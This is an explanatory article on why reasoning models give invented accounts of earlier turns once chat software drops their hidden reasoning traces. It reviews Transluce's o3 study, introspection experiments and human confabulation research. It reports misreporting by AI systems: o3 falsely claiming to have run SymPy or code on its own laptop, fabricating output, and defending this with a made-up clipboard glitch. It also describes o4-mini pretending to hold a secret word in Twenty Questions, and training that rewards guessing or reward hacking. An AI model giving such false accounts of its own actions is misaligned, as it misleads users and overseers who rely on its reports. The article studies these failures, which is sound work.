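# Dropped reasoning and invented explanations in multi-turn chats with AI models

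## What can a chat model see of its own earlier reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Vendors also call the trace the chain of thought, or thinking. Most chat products do not show users the trace in full. In many systems, the software that runs the conversation also removes the trace when the user sends the next message, so the model receives only the visible exchange. A user who then asks "how did you get that?" is asking about text the model no longer has. A question about how an earlier answer came about is called a process question.

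In April 2025 the research group Transluce suggested that dropping reasoning traces pushes models to invent plausible accounts of what they did. Is this true, and if so, what share of the invented explanations that users see does it account for? Several 2026 models now keep earlier reasoning by default, including the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, and Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

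### What the model reads

Language models work on tokens, which OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) defines as small units of text such as a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, produces the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Its context is the text it can see while doing this. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The larger current Claude models have room for a million tokens.

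A chat model has no record of the conversation except the text in its input. Chatting does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so between messages the model keeps no memory of what it has read or written. The software has to supply the conversation again each time. Anthropic describes the input at each turn as all the previous history plus the new user message, so a model answering the tenth question also rereads the first nine. Developers are charged for this repeated input even when they don't resend it themselves. OpenAI lets them link a new request to a stored conversation, but it still charges for all the earlier input tokens at each request.

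A turn is everything the model produces between one user message and the next. In a simple chat, that means a trace and then an answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that the trace consists of the same sort of tokens as the answer, which the model writes into a scratchpad first. Special markers separate the two, and a program uses these markers to send the trace and the answer to different places.

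The reasoning trace is often the larger part of what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives an example in which o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, produced 148 tokens in response to a request for a joke. Of these, 128 were reasoning, and the user received the other 20, a joke about atoms. If the user had then asked why the model chose that joke, the model would have received only those 20 tokens of its earlier output.

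Prompt caching does not give the model a hidden memory of a dropped trace. Vendors store part of the computation from earlier readings to save time and money, but the system can reuse it only as far as the new input matches the old one from the beginning. OpenAI notes that removing the trace breaks this match, so the system has to process everything after that point again, from the shortened text.

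Many products show the user a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. A separate model writes it, and Anthropic states that the model that did the thinking does not receive it. A user may therefore read a description of how the model reached its answer and reasonably assume that the model can see it too, when the model has neither the summary nor the trace. Such gaps are often hard for users to notice. OpenAI also acknowledges in the Model Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the system cuts parts of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

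Hiding a trace from the user and dropping it from the context are separate decisions. OpenAI says it hides traces because they may contain content that breaks its rules for answers and because they are commercially valuable. Neither reason requires removing them from the model's context. GPT-5.6 models receive their earlier reasoning again at later turns, even though it is hidden from the user. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models, and read the whole trace, but the standard format removes it from the next turn.

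### One chat, two inputs

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24. The model works it out from the easier product 17 × 25 and answers 408. The user then asks how it did that. The table shows the text the model then receives, from top to bottom, in a system that keeps the reasoning trace from the first answer and in one that drops it.

| Piece of text | First trace retained | First trace dropped |
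|---|---|---|
| First question | What is 17 × 24? | What is 17 × 24? |
| Reasoning trace | 17 × 25 is 425. That is one 17 too many. 425 − 17 = 408. | **(vanished)** |
| First answer | 17 × 24 = 408. | 17 × 24 = 408. |
| Second question | How did you work that out? | How did you work that out? |

In a real system, a short marker before each piece shows whether it comes from the user or the model, and the input ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. The word "vanished" is only for the reader. In the model's input, the first answer follows the first question with no blank line or note to show that something is missing. Anthropic says that those of its models that drop earlier traces process the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there".

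The example is made up, but OpenAI's guide to harmony, the text format that gpt-oss uses, contains a similar real one. The user asks for 2 + 2. The model writes a trace of a few words, noting that this is simple arithmetic, and then answers. The user then asks for 9 / 2. The guide shows the input that the developer should now send, which includes the first question, the first answer and the new question, but not the trace. According to the guide, the model needs its input in this form to work properly.

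A model that has to explain the 408 can read the method from its reasoning trace if the trace is still in the context. If the trace has been dropped, the context contains the product but not the method, and many methods give 408. The model could have split 24 into 20 and 4 and added 340 + 68, or split 17 into 10 and 7 and added 240 + 168. Both sums are correct, so a user who checks the explanation will find no arithmetic error. But the claim that the model used that method a moment ago is false, and checking the arithmetic can't reveal this.

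Even the left-hand column restores only what the model wrote down. That trace may not be faithful, meaning it may not show what actually determined the answer.

### Why tool calls do not end a turn

Reasoning traces normally stay in the context until the turn ends. During a turn, a reasoning model often stops to use a tool, a program such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The model writes a request, other software runs the program and adds the result to the conversation, and the model rereads the context and continues. If the trace were removed when the model stopped, the context would contain the result but no record of why the model had requested it.

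The harmony guide gives an example of such a case. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. gpt-oss writes in its trace that it needs the weather function, then writes a request with the city's name. The function returns "sunny" and a temperature of 20 degrees. OpenAI then has the developer send the model the question, the trace, the request and the result, in that order, and the model uses them to write its answer. OpenAI counts these two calls to the model as a single turn. Anthropic does the same, even though its interface files the tool's result as a user message.

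Now the user asks about tomorrow. This new message from a person ends the old turn, so a system that drops reasoning removes the trace and keeps the rest. Anthropic shows what remains of a similar exchange about Paris on its older models: the question, the tool call, the tool's result and the answer.

Dropping the reasoning trace affects some questions about process more than others. If a user asks "Why did you check San Francisco and not Oakland?" and the reason was only in the trace, the model can no longer see it. But the model can still answer "Did you look that up, or did you guess?" because the call and its result are still in the context. The same goes for "Did you run that code?" Where tool calls are kept, a context without one is good evidence that no code ran. A model that claims otherwise is contradicting a record it can see, so the missing trace is a weaker excuse.

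This evidence may also be lost in at least one setup. gpt-oss writes its ordinary function calls in one labelled stream and its trace in another, but calls to its built-in Python and browser tools normally go into the same stream as the trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop every message in the trace's stream once a final answer is out, and adds that function calls in the other stream can remain. Taken literally, this rule deletes the record of code that the model ran. At the next turn, the model would then be unable to tell whether its answer came from a Python calculation or from mental arithmetic.

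### Confabulation, lie and error

A confabulation is a false account that a speaker gives as fact when they lack the true one. The word comes from the study of memory disorders in people. Applied to a model, it describes a statement and what was or wasn't in the context when the model made it. It doesn't imply anything about what, if anything, the model experiences.

Confabulation differs from an ordinary factual error. If the model had answered 418 instead of 408, anyone with a calculator could have corrected it. If it answers 408 and then, with its reasoning trace gone, says that it added 340 and 68, it is confabulating. Every number in that explanation is correct. The mistake is about what the model did earlier, which the user has no similar way to check.

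To lie, a speaker must have the truth and hide it. If the trace with 425 − 17 is still in the context and the model reports 340 + 68, it may be lying, though it may also have misread the trace. If the trace has been dropped, the model can't be lying about its method, because the context held no true account to hide. A user who relies on the statement is misled either way, but a model that conceals a record would call for a different remedy than a model that has none.

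Under this definition, an explanation that is correct by chance is not a confabulation. For example, a model without its trace may generate an explanation that includes 17 × 25 as an intermediate step, and this may match the original reasoning even though the model produced it in the same way as a false explanation. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs a copy of the original trace, which large vendors generally do not provide for their hosted models.

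A model without its reasoning trace also doesn't have to invent an explanation. It could reply that its earlier working is no longer available and that one way to reach 408 is to add 340 and 68. This reply gives the same arithmetic without making a false claim about how the model reached its answer.

Some invented accounts include a fabricated action, which is a claim to have done something the model did not do. For example, a model may say "I checked this in Python" when it ran no code. Such claims are easier to test than claims about method, because running code leaves a record outside the model, in the logs of the software that runs it.

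## Where does the hypothesis come from, and what did the first investigation find?

Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release. Neil Chowdhury, Daniel Johnson and colleagues at the lab published their findings in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* on 16 April 2025, the day o3 came out. They found that o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done, and defended these claims at length when a tester confronted it. Most of their work concerns false claims of having run code.

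Transluce tested o3 without a code tool, so the model could write a program but not run it. This made its claims to have run code easy to judge, because any such claim was false, whatever the trace contained.

### A prime number divisible by 3

Transluce's announcement, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, describes a conversation in which a user asks o3 for a random prime number. When the user challenges the answer, o3 replies that it has "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number is prime.

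Someone who had tested the number might talk that way. To test very large numbers, programs often pick a random value and use it to check a relation that holds for every prime and fails for most other numbers. In the Miller–Rabin test, a common version, a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing a single round, and a chance below one in a trillion of passing 20. But o3 had no program to run such a test with.

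When the user presses further, o3 says that it checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and shows output that includes performance figures. The number is divisible by 3, as anyone can confirm by summing its digits. A working primality program rejects such a number almost at once, so the output can't have come from a real run on that number.

o3 still doesn't admit that it ran no code. It says that it typed the number incorrectly. It had generated a real prime, it claims, but lost it to a clipboard glitch, and it can't recover the original because it has already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

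| Point in the conversation | What o3 claims | Is it an account of an earlier turn? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a prime | This number is prime | No, it is a claim about arithmetic |
| The user challenges the number | There is overwhelming statistical evidence for it | Partly, since it implies that o3 ran a test |
| The user presses further | SymPy confirmed it, and here is the output | Yes |
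| The error comes to light | A typing mistake and a clipboard glitch spoiled a real prime | Yes |

The wrong number is an ordinary factual error. o3 gave it in its first turn, when there was no earlier reasoning trace to drop.

The later claims are also harder to check than the earlier ones. The user could test the number, and that test also discredited the SymPy output, but nobody can test a story about a lost prime and a closed interpreter. o3 brought up the clipboard without being asked, and that detail has no bearing on the arithmetic and only serves to defend its previous claim.

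### How Transluce looked for more cases

Human testers wrote some of the conversations. To get many more, Transluce used investigator agents, which are language models instructed to play the user and elicit a chosen behaviour from another model. Transluce built its agents on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent writes a message, reads the reply and decides what to ask next. The agents had example conversations to learn from in the few-shot runs but not in the zero-shot runs.

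A grader then scored the severity of the behaviour from 1 to 5. Transluce counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the investigator, meaning that the tested model had made a serious false claim. Each model had 400 zero-shot and 500 few-shot conversations, except o3, which had 2,000 few-shot ones.

These samples are large enough that chance alone should not distort the results much. If the conversations are independent, a success rate from 500 of them has a margin of error of at most about 4.4 percentage points, and one from 2,000 has a margin of at most about 2.2. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate applies to ordinary use, because it measures how often a model makes false claims about running code when another model is trying to elicit them. Ordinary users ask for primes less often and rarely cross-examine the answer, so the rate among them could be far lower.

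The agents also adapt to the replies they get, so no two models faced the same series of questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been better at provoking some models than others. Transluce warns readers not to treat the scores as a general ranking of truthfulness.

### The o-series and the GPT series

Transluce compared five OpenAI models. Three of them, o3, o1 and o3-mini, belong to the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models at the time. The other two were GPT models, which did not yet write a hidden reasoning trace before answering. False claims about using a code tool appeared in all three o-series models and were more common there than in the GPT models.

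This is the pattern to expect if dropped reasoning traces cause invented explanations. An o-series model loses access to its reasoning after each turn, while a GPT-series model of that period had no hidden reasoning and could see everything it had written.

But the two groups differ in other ways too. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with the models, says the o-series is trained with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If that training teaches a model to bluff, the o-series would also do worse in the comparison, whether or not its earlier traces are dropped. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. Running the same model on the same conversations with and without its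 earlier traces could, but Transluce did not do this.

A severity score also doesn't show when in a conversation the problem began. A model that falsely says "I ran this in Python" in its first answer still has its whole reasoning trace available. If it makes the claim only when the user later asks how it got a number, it may be making up an explanation because the trace is gone. Both conversations could score 4 or 5, but only the second could support the idea that missing traces cause the problem.

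### The laptop

Transluce searched the o3 transcripts with Docent, its tool for finding patterns in large collections of model conversations. It found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and then copied the numbers into its answer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* mentions one version of this claim, in which the laptop was a 2021 MacBook Pro. Transluce also counted 352 instances in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

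These counts show that the prime number conversation was not an isolated case. They do not measure how often users would encounter such claims, because testers and agents had steered the conversations towards them.

Missing traces alone do not easily explain o3's story about a laptop. A dropped trace can leave o3 without a true account of where its numbers came from, but o3 never had a laptop, so there was no record of one to lose. The content of the story must have come from somewhere else, and one likely source is the text o3 learned from, in which programmers often mention running code on their own machines.

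### The causes Transluce listed

Transluce did not blame dropped traces alone. Its report lists several other causes, most of which could affect any chat model.

One is ordinary hallucination, in which language models produce plausible but false statements. OpenAI's own tests showed this problem in the same models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, Slashdot reports that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini. The smaller o4-mini reached 48%. According to thezvi, OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall. Dropped traces can't explain why o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, because a question about a person doesn't depend on any earlier turn.

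Training on human ratings could also encourage false claims. Raters often can't tell whether a model ran a program. If they prefer "I checked this in Python" to "I have no way to check this", the model learns to write the first sentence whether or not it is true. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The same kind of training can make models too ready to agree with users. A user who asks what Python printed assumes that Python ran, and a model that accepts this assumption will make up the output.

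Transluce also pointed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and the conditions in which people use it. At o3's release, OpenAI said it had trained the model to reason about when and how to use tools. The released version could search the web and run Python, sometimes out of the user's sight. If o3 had such tools during training, "I ran this in Python" would often have been true then. It had no tools in Transluce's tests, but it could have kept the habit of mentioning them. If this explanation is right, false claims of tool use should be rarer in ChatGPT, where o3 did have Python, but a developer who used o3 without tools would have been working under the same conditions as Transluce.

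Another suggested cause, more specific to reasoning models, is that much of their reinforcement learning is outcome-based, meaning the score depends on the final answer and not on how the model reached it. If a model gets no points for admitting that it doesn't know, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores higher on average, so training may encourage blind guessing. Transluce added that pretending to use a code tool may improve accuracy on some training tasks. A model that writes out line by line what a program would print may well reach the right answer, and it then gets the same score as if it had run the program. Transluce suggested that the same habit confuses the model on other tasks.

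### The argument about dropped traces

The remaining cause on Transluce's list is the dropped reasoning trace. The argument goes as follows:

1. An o-series model rereads its earlier answer without the trace behind it.
2. The user asks a process question that only the trace could settle.
3. The context no longer contains enough information for a true report. Telling the truth may be "unavailable" to the model.
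4. The model has to reply somehow, and the other causes on the list push it towards a plausible account.

The dropped trace explains why the model lacks the true account (steps 1 to 3), but not why the model fails to say so. Hallucination, agreeableness and the training to guess explain that failure (step 4). Transluce therefore presents dropped traces as a contributor to the invented explanations, not as their whole cause.

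The word "unavailable" is also more accurate for some questions than for others. If the user asks o3 how it picked the digits of its prime, and the answer was in the trace, o3 can no longer see it. But if the user asks whether o3 ran SymPy, o3 can answer without the old trace, because its input offered no code tool and contained no call to one.

Transluce could be defended on the grounds that the released o3 uses tools inside its hidden reasoning. If the software drops the record of those calls along with the reasoning, as the published rule for gpt-oss would, a model used to such conversations could not conclude from a missing call that no code ran. This would help explain the false SymPy claim. But it is an inference from how the tools work, and Transluce's tests do not show that o3 learned this.

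Transluce used the same argument to explain two patterns in the transcripts, doubling down and sudden reversals. Once o3 has written that it used SymPy, it sees that statement again at the next turn, but not the earlier reasoning that could contradict it, so a further story about a typing mistake is consistent with everything it has said so far.

The same gap can also make the model reverse its account. Without a record to settle the matter, it has only the conversation to go on, so a firm enough denial from the user may lead it to admit that it never had a code tool. The admission would be true, but the model could have produced it in much the same way as the SymPy story, by writing what seemed to fit.

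Early users complained about the same stubbornness. thezvi quotes one, Mena Fleischman, who found that o1 could never back down after a mistake and that the only hope was to start over or edit the prompt. Fleischman thought o3 was no better. Starting over removes the false statement from the context, so Transluce's account can explain why it helps when arguing does not. But starting over would also help with any model that gives too much weight to its own earlier words, even one that could still see all its reasoning.

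Daniel Johnson, one of the study's authors, soon reported an observation that seems to conflict with the hypothesis. In some conversations, the summary of o3's reasoning showed a plan to tell the truth, but o3 then made something up. That reasoning came from the current turn, so it was still in the context when o3 wrote its answer. Johnson did not say how often this happened, and a summary can misrepresent the full reasoning. If the summaries were accurate, however, o3 gave a false account in those cases even though the truth was available to it.

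## Why would a missing record lead to an invented account and not to an admission?

Transluce's argument depends on two claims that need separate support: a model can't truthfully report a trace it no longer has, and its incentives will tend to lead it to invent an account anyway.

### What the visible text can reveal

A user asks a question x, the model produces a reasoning trace r and a visible answer y, and the user later asks a question q about the process. The network computes the probability of each possible account of the earlier turn, e, from the text in its context. The account comes from the distribution p(e | x, r, y, q), meaning the probability of e given x, r, y and q, if the trace is still in the context, and from p(e | x, y, q) if the software has dropped it.

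The second distribution does not contain r. Suppose that two copies of a model both answer that 17 × 24 = 408. In its trace, one copy subtracted 17 from 425, while the other added 340 and 68. Once the software drops both traces, the two copies have the same text to work from, so each is as likely as the other to describe any given method. If they give the same account, at least one of them is wrong. The account e is therefore independent of r once x, y and q are fixed, which means it carries no information about the trace beyond what the visible text already reveals.

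The visible text may show much of the method, since some answers set out their steps and some questions allow only one sensible approach. Suppose that 70% of the traces that would take the model from this question to this answer use one method, and 30% use another. A model that always names the common method will be right 70% of the time, which is the best any policy can do without the trace. A model that names each method as often as it uses it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In both cases, the correct accounts come from knowledge of what usually happens, not from the trace.

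The words of an answer might seem to preserve some of the reasoning behind them, because the network computes more than text. As it reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's internal state, which later tokens draw on. Each state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A model that rereads an unchanged text therefore recomputes the same states, apart from rounding, including the states behind choices it never put into words.

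There is some evidence that later states pick up what happened in earlier ones. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers injected a concept into a model's states at an earlier point in the context by adding the pattern of numbers that represents it. In its replies, the model denied that this had happened. But when the researchers checked which words its intermediate layers favoured, they found clear signs that the network had registered the injection. These signs faded in the final layers.

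This method also fails when the trace is deleted. When the model first wrote "408", its internal state at that token depended on the subtraction from 425 in the trace. At the next turn, the network recomputes that state from only the question and the earlier words of the answer, so the new state is different and stores nothing of the original computation. A model that answered without a trace can recompute its original states, because the full context of its answer is still available, but it may not be able to put them into words.

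### Why not just admit it?

A model whose earlier reasoning has been dropped could always truthfully reply, "I cannot see how I did that." One reason it doesn't is that nothing in its input marks the gap, so it may be unable to detect that the reasoning ever existed. To give the honest reply, it would need to have learned from training or from its instructions that its earlier reasoning disappears, and then apply that fact to the current conversation.

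Giving a model information about how it works can greatly change what it reports about itself. *Latent Introspection* reports that adding accurate information about how introspection in AI models works to the prompt raised sensitivity to injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The experiment didn't involve deleting reasoning traces, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a model may fail to report something about itself because it lacks a correct description of its situation.

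Another reason is that the model learned to imitate human writing. When someone in a novel, an interview or a forum thread is asked how they reached a conclusion, they nearly always give a reason and rarely say that they no longer have access to their reasoning. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, 2025) examines two self-reports by language models and concludes that one of them is best explained as mimicry of how humans report on themselves. The paper argues that a report counts as introspection only if the model's actual internal states help to cause what the report claims. An account of a dropped trace fails that condition because the states it describes no longer exist when the model writes it.

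Mahowald (2026), working with Harvey Lederman, repeated the injection experiment on large open models and found that they could often detect that something odd had happened without being able to identify the concept. When asked what it was, the models tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Wrong guesses also came sooner than right ones. A model asked how it reached 408, without access to its trace, is in a similar position. It has good reason to think it reached the number somehow, and a typical method is the easiest answer to give.

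### When guessing pays

Training can strengthen the habit. Suppose that a rater gives a correct account a reward of 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a false account a penalty of c. If the likeliest account is right with probability 0.7, the average reward for giving it is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × c.

This is above zero, and so better than an admission, as long as c is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A rater who punishes a false account as much as they reward a true one would still train the model to guess.

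That calculation assumes that raters can tell a true account from a false one, but they often can't when the account is about past actions. Suppose they catch only a fraction d of false accounts and reward the rest as if they were true. If the account has probability p of being right, guessing is now the better choice unless the penalty c exceeds 1/((1 − p) × d) − 1. The table gives the penalty above which an admission is better.

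| Chance that the likeliest account is right | Penalty needed if raters catch every false account | Penalty needed if raters catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 13 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 32 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

The required penalty rises as the model's guesses become more accurate. A model that can predict its own usual behavior well gains more from guessing, and its false accounts will be harder to spot because they describe what it normally does.

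These rewards are made up, and real training mixes many kinds of task and grader. The model doesn't need to work out any odds, because training favours whatever scored well. The calculation also assumes that raters give an admission no reward. Some raters may prefer an admission, and any positive reward for it lowers the penalty needed for honesty to score higher.

### The same pattern in people

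Psychologists have long known that people give fluent reasons for choices whose causes they can't see. The classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), combines a review of earlier research with several small new studies. In one of these, run in a shop as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

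In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

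Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked what caused their response judge what would plausibly have caused it and report that, instead of consulting a memory of the process. If so, someone who was never in the experiment should be able to give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having subjects read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts between copies, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Subjects rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was, then stated how each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and instead answered general questions, such as how someone's good looks would affect their liking for her.

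| Judgement | Subjects' reports against observers' guesses | Subjects' reports against true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On three of the four judgements, the subjects' reports barely correlated with what had influenced them but agreed closely with the guesses of observers who had not been there. On the fourth, intelligence, the subjects were very accurate, but so were the observers, at 0.98, because people generally know which facts are supposed to bear on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

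Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Critics soon objected to their statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the subjects did have access to their own reasoning. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts them with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a valuable source of data about thought. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research but no experimental programme was continuing its work. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites newer experiments, some of which found that people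 can report quite accurately how much weight they gave to different considerations.

Only a fairly limited lesson carries over to models. People can give confident, sensible accounts of their own behaviour without access to its causes, and they don't seem to notice that they are guessing. A fluent account is therefore no sign that the speaker had a record to consult. However, the shoppers never had a readable record of the process, whereas a reasoning model wrote one and the software then deleted it.

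### Would another model do as well?

If a model without its reasoning trace is like an outside observer, and can use only the visible text and general knowledge, then another model that reads the same transcript should give an equally good account of the first model's reasoning.

The argument about information doesn't quite guarantee this, because the same parameters produced the dropped trace and now produce the account. The account may therefore reflect the model's habits better than an outsider's would. The model can also solve 17 × 24 again in its new trace and describe the method it used this time. If it nearly always computes 17 × 25 and subtracts 17, that description will usually be right, whereas another model might split the 24 and so describe the wrong method. A stricter prediction that allows for such habits is that the account should match the dropped trace no better than it matches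 a different trace in which the same model reached the same answer to the same question.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here deletes a trace and runs that comparison, but several examine whether models can report on themselves better than an outsider can. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection in these terms. Under their definition, a model introspects only if it gets at its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads their temperature off a thermometer has learned something about themselves, but not by introspection.

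They tested the idea on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the true setting. Models judging their own sentences did no better than models judging the sentences of others, and neither did better than chance. This matches the outside-reader prediction, but temperature is an unusually hard target because the software applies it after the network has finished its computation, so a model could learn about it only from the words that came out.

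Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report evidence to the contrary in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model, the predictor, then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the predictor's improvement with the explanation, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, it has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, a score of 33%.

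Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

The simple form of the prediction fails here, but not by much. Across the five families, the outsiders' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high as the models' own. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from reasoning traces, since most of the models had a trace to draw on when they explained themselves. Gemma 3, the one family that doesn't write traces, had the smallest advantage over the outsiders, 1.7 points, but it was still clearly above zero. This result fits the idea that a model has some information about its own habits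 even with no trace to read, but it doesn't show whether a model can recover a particular trace after the software has deleted it.

Extra training widens the advantage in some tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models explained their own internal features, and how parts of the input affected their output, better than other models did, including more capable ones. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder's group thought the model might be simulating its own behaviour. A model might reconstruct a dropped trace in the same way, but it would produce its usual reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning that was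 dropped.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) responds to the more optimistic claims. Some earlier studies had asked models to predict, from examples, labels computed from their own internal states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before the network had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. On one task, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3. They also revisited the injection experiments, adding trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, so they seem to detect that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their internal states. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models behind the best-known injection result.

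*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings on certain tasks in favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. Conditions are usually not favourable when a user asks a model how it got an answer, and they are worse when the reasoning trace has been dropped. The model may have a slight advantage from knowing its own habits, but most of what it can say could also come from a well-informed stranger, who would probably admit to guessing.

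### Trusting an earlier self

A missing trace also gives a model a fairly good reason to stand by its earlier answer. A nurse might find a note from last week, in her own handwriting, that says "Do not give this patient penicillin." The note doesn't explain why, and she can't remember. She would be foolish to ignore it just because a visitor says it must be a mistake, since she presumably had a reason for writing it.

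Suppose, for example, that 90% of a model's answers are right, and that users challenge 20% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users challenge 180 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so a challenged answer is still right 69% of the time. A model that gave in to every challenge would abandon more than two correct answers for every error it corrected. If the model could see its original reasoning, it could check the steps for a mistake. Without that record, it can recalculate or give weight to what it wrote before.

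This policy goes wrong when the earlier statement is itself an invented account. The first answer deserved some trust because the model had reasoned about the question before giving it. No such reasoning supports its later claim to have checked the answer in Python, but at the next turn both appear in the conversation as confident statements by the model.

From here, a model can go on defending its invented account through a series of sensible steps. If SymPy really had confirmed o3's supposed prime, the faulty number on the screen couldn't be the one it tested, so a typing error would be a natural guess. The clipboard glitch and the closed interpreter would then explain why the true prime is missing. Each story is a reasonable inference from the one before, but they all depend on a check that never took place. Similarly, in guessing games, a model may choose later replies to fit its earlier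 ones because the secret word was never in the visible text.

This account doesn't explain where the first false claim came from, and it assumes the model overlooked the evidence that it had no code tool. A model trained on raters who prefer consistency would also defend its earlier words, even if it could see its old reasoning. The two explanations predict different behavior when the model can read its old trace and the trace plainly contradicts its claim, for example with a note that no code ran. A model that was only trusting its earlier words should then change its story, while one trained to look consistent may not.

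## What happens when a model must remember something it only thought?

Outsiders can rarely check a model's account against the dropped trace, but a hidden-choice game partly solves this problem. The model silently picks something, such as a word or a number, and answers questions about it over several turns. If the software has dropped the trace containing the choice, an observer can often tell from the answers alone.

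### One game, two mystery words

A forum user asked o4-mini to pick a mystery word for a game of Twenty Questions, think about it and keep it secret. o4-mini thought for three seconds and replied that it had a word in mind. The user could read summaries of its reasoning at many of the later turns, and they showed no sign of a word chosen at the start. When the user asked whether the object was alive, o4-mini considered an elephant, a piano, a volcano and a guitar, according to the summary. Two questions later, it was leaning towards a paperclip. At the next question, it told the user the object was bigger than a breadbox, which ruled out the paperclip.

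From then on, the summaries read as if o4-mini were the one guessing the word. It lists its earlier answers as clues and looks for an object that fits. In one summary, it mentions trying to figure out "what the user's describing", as if the user knew the secret word. The Statue of Liberty first comes up at question five, as one of four candidates. When the user guesses it at question 17, o4-mini confirms that this was the word.

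The user then went back and replaced the eighth question, whether the object was in North America, with whether it had been physically impressive for its time. The user next asked whether people sail under it on their way to a major American city. o4-mini answered yes to both new questions and soon confirmed that its word was the Golden Gate Bridge. The two games share their first seven questions and answers, so a word fixed at the start would be the same in both. The sailing question was leading, but a player thinking of the Statue of Liberty would have answered no.

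Neither game contains a visible contradiction. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of test games for language models, includes a version of Twenty Questions in which the model loses if it contradicts an earlier answer. o4-mini would have won both games under that rule. It reconstructed a plausible word well enough at each turn that only the second game revealed that it was doing so.

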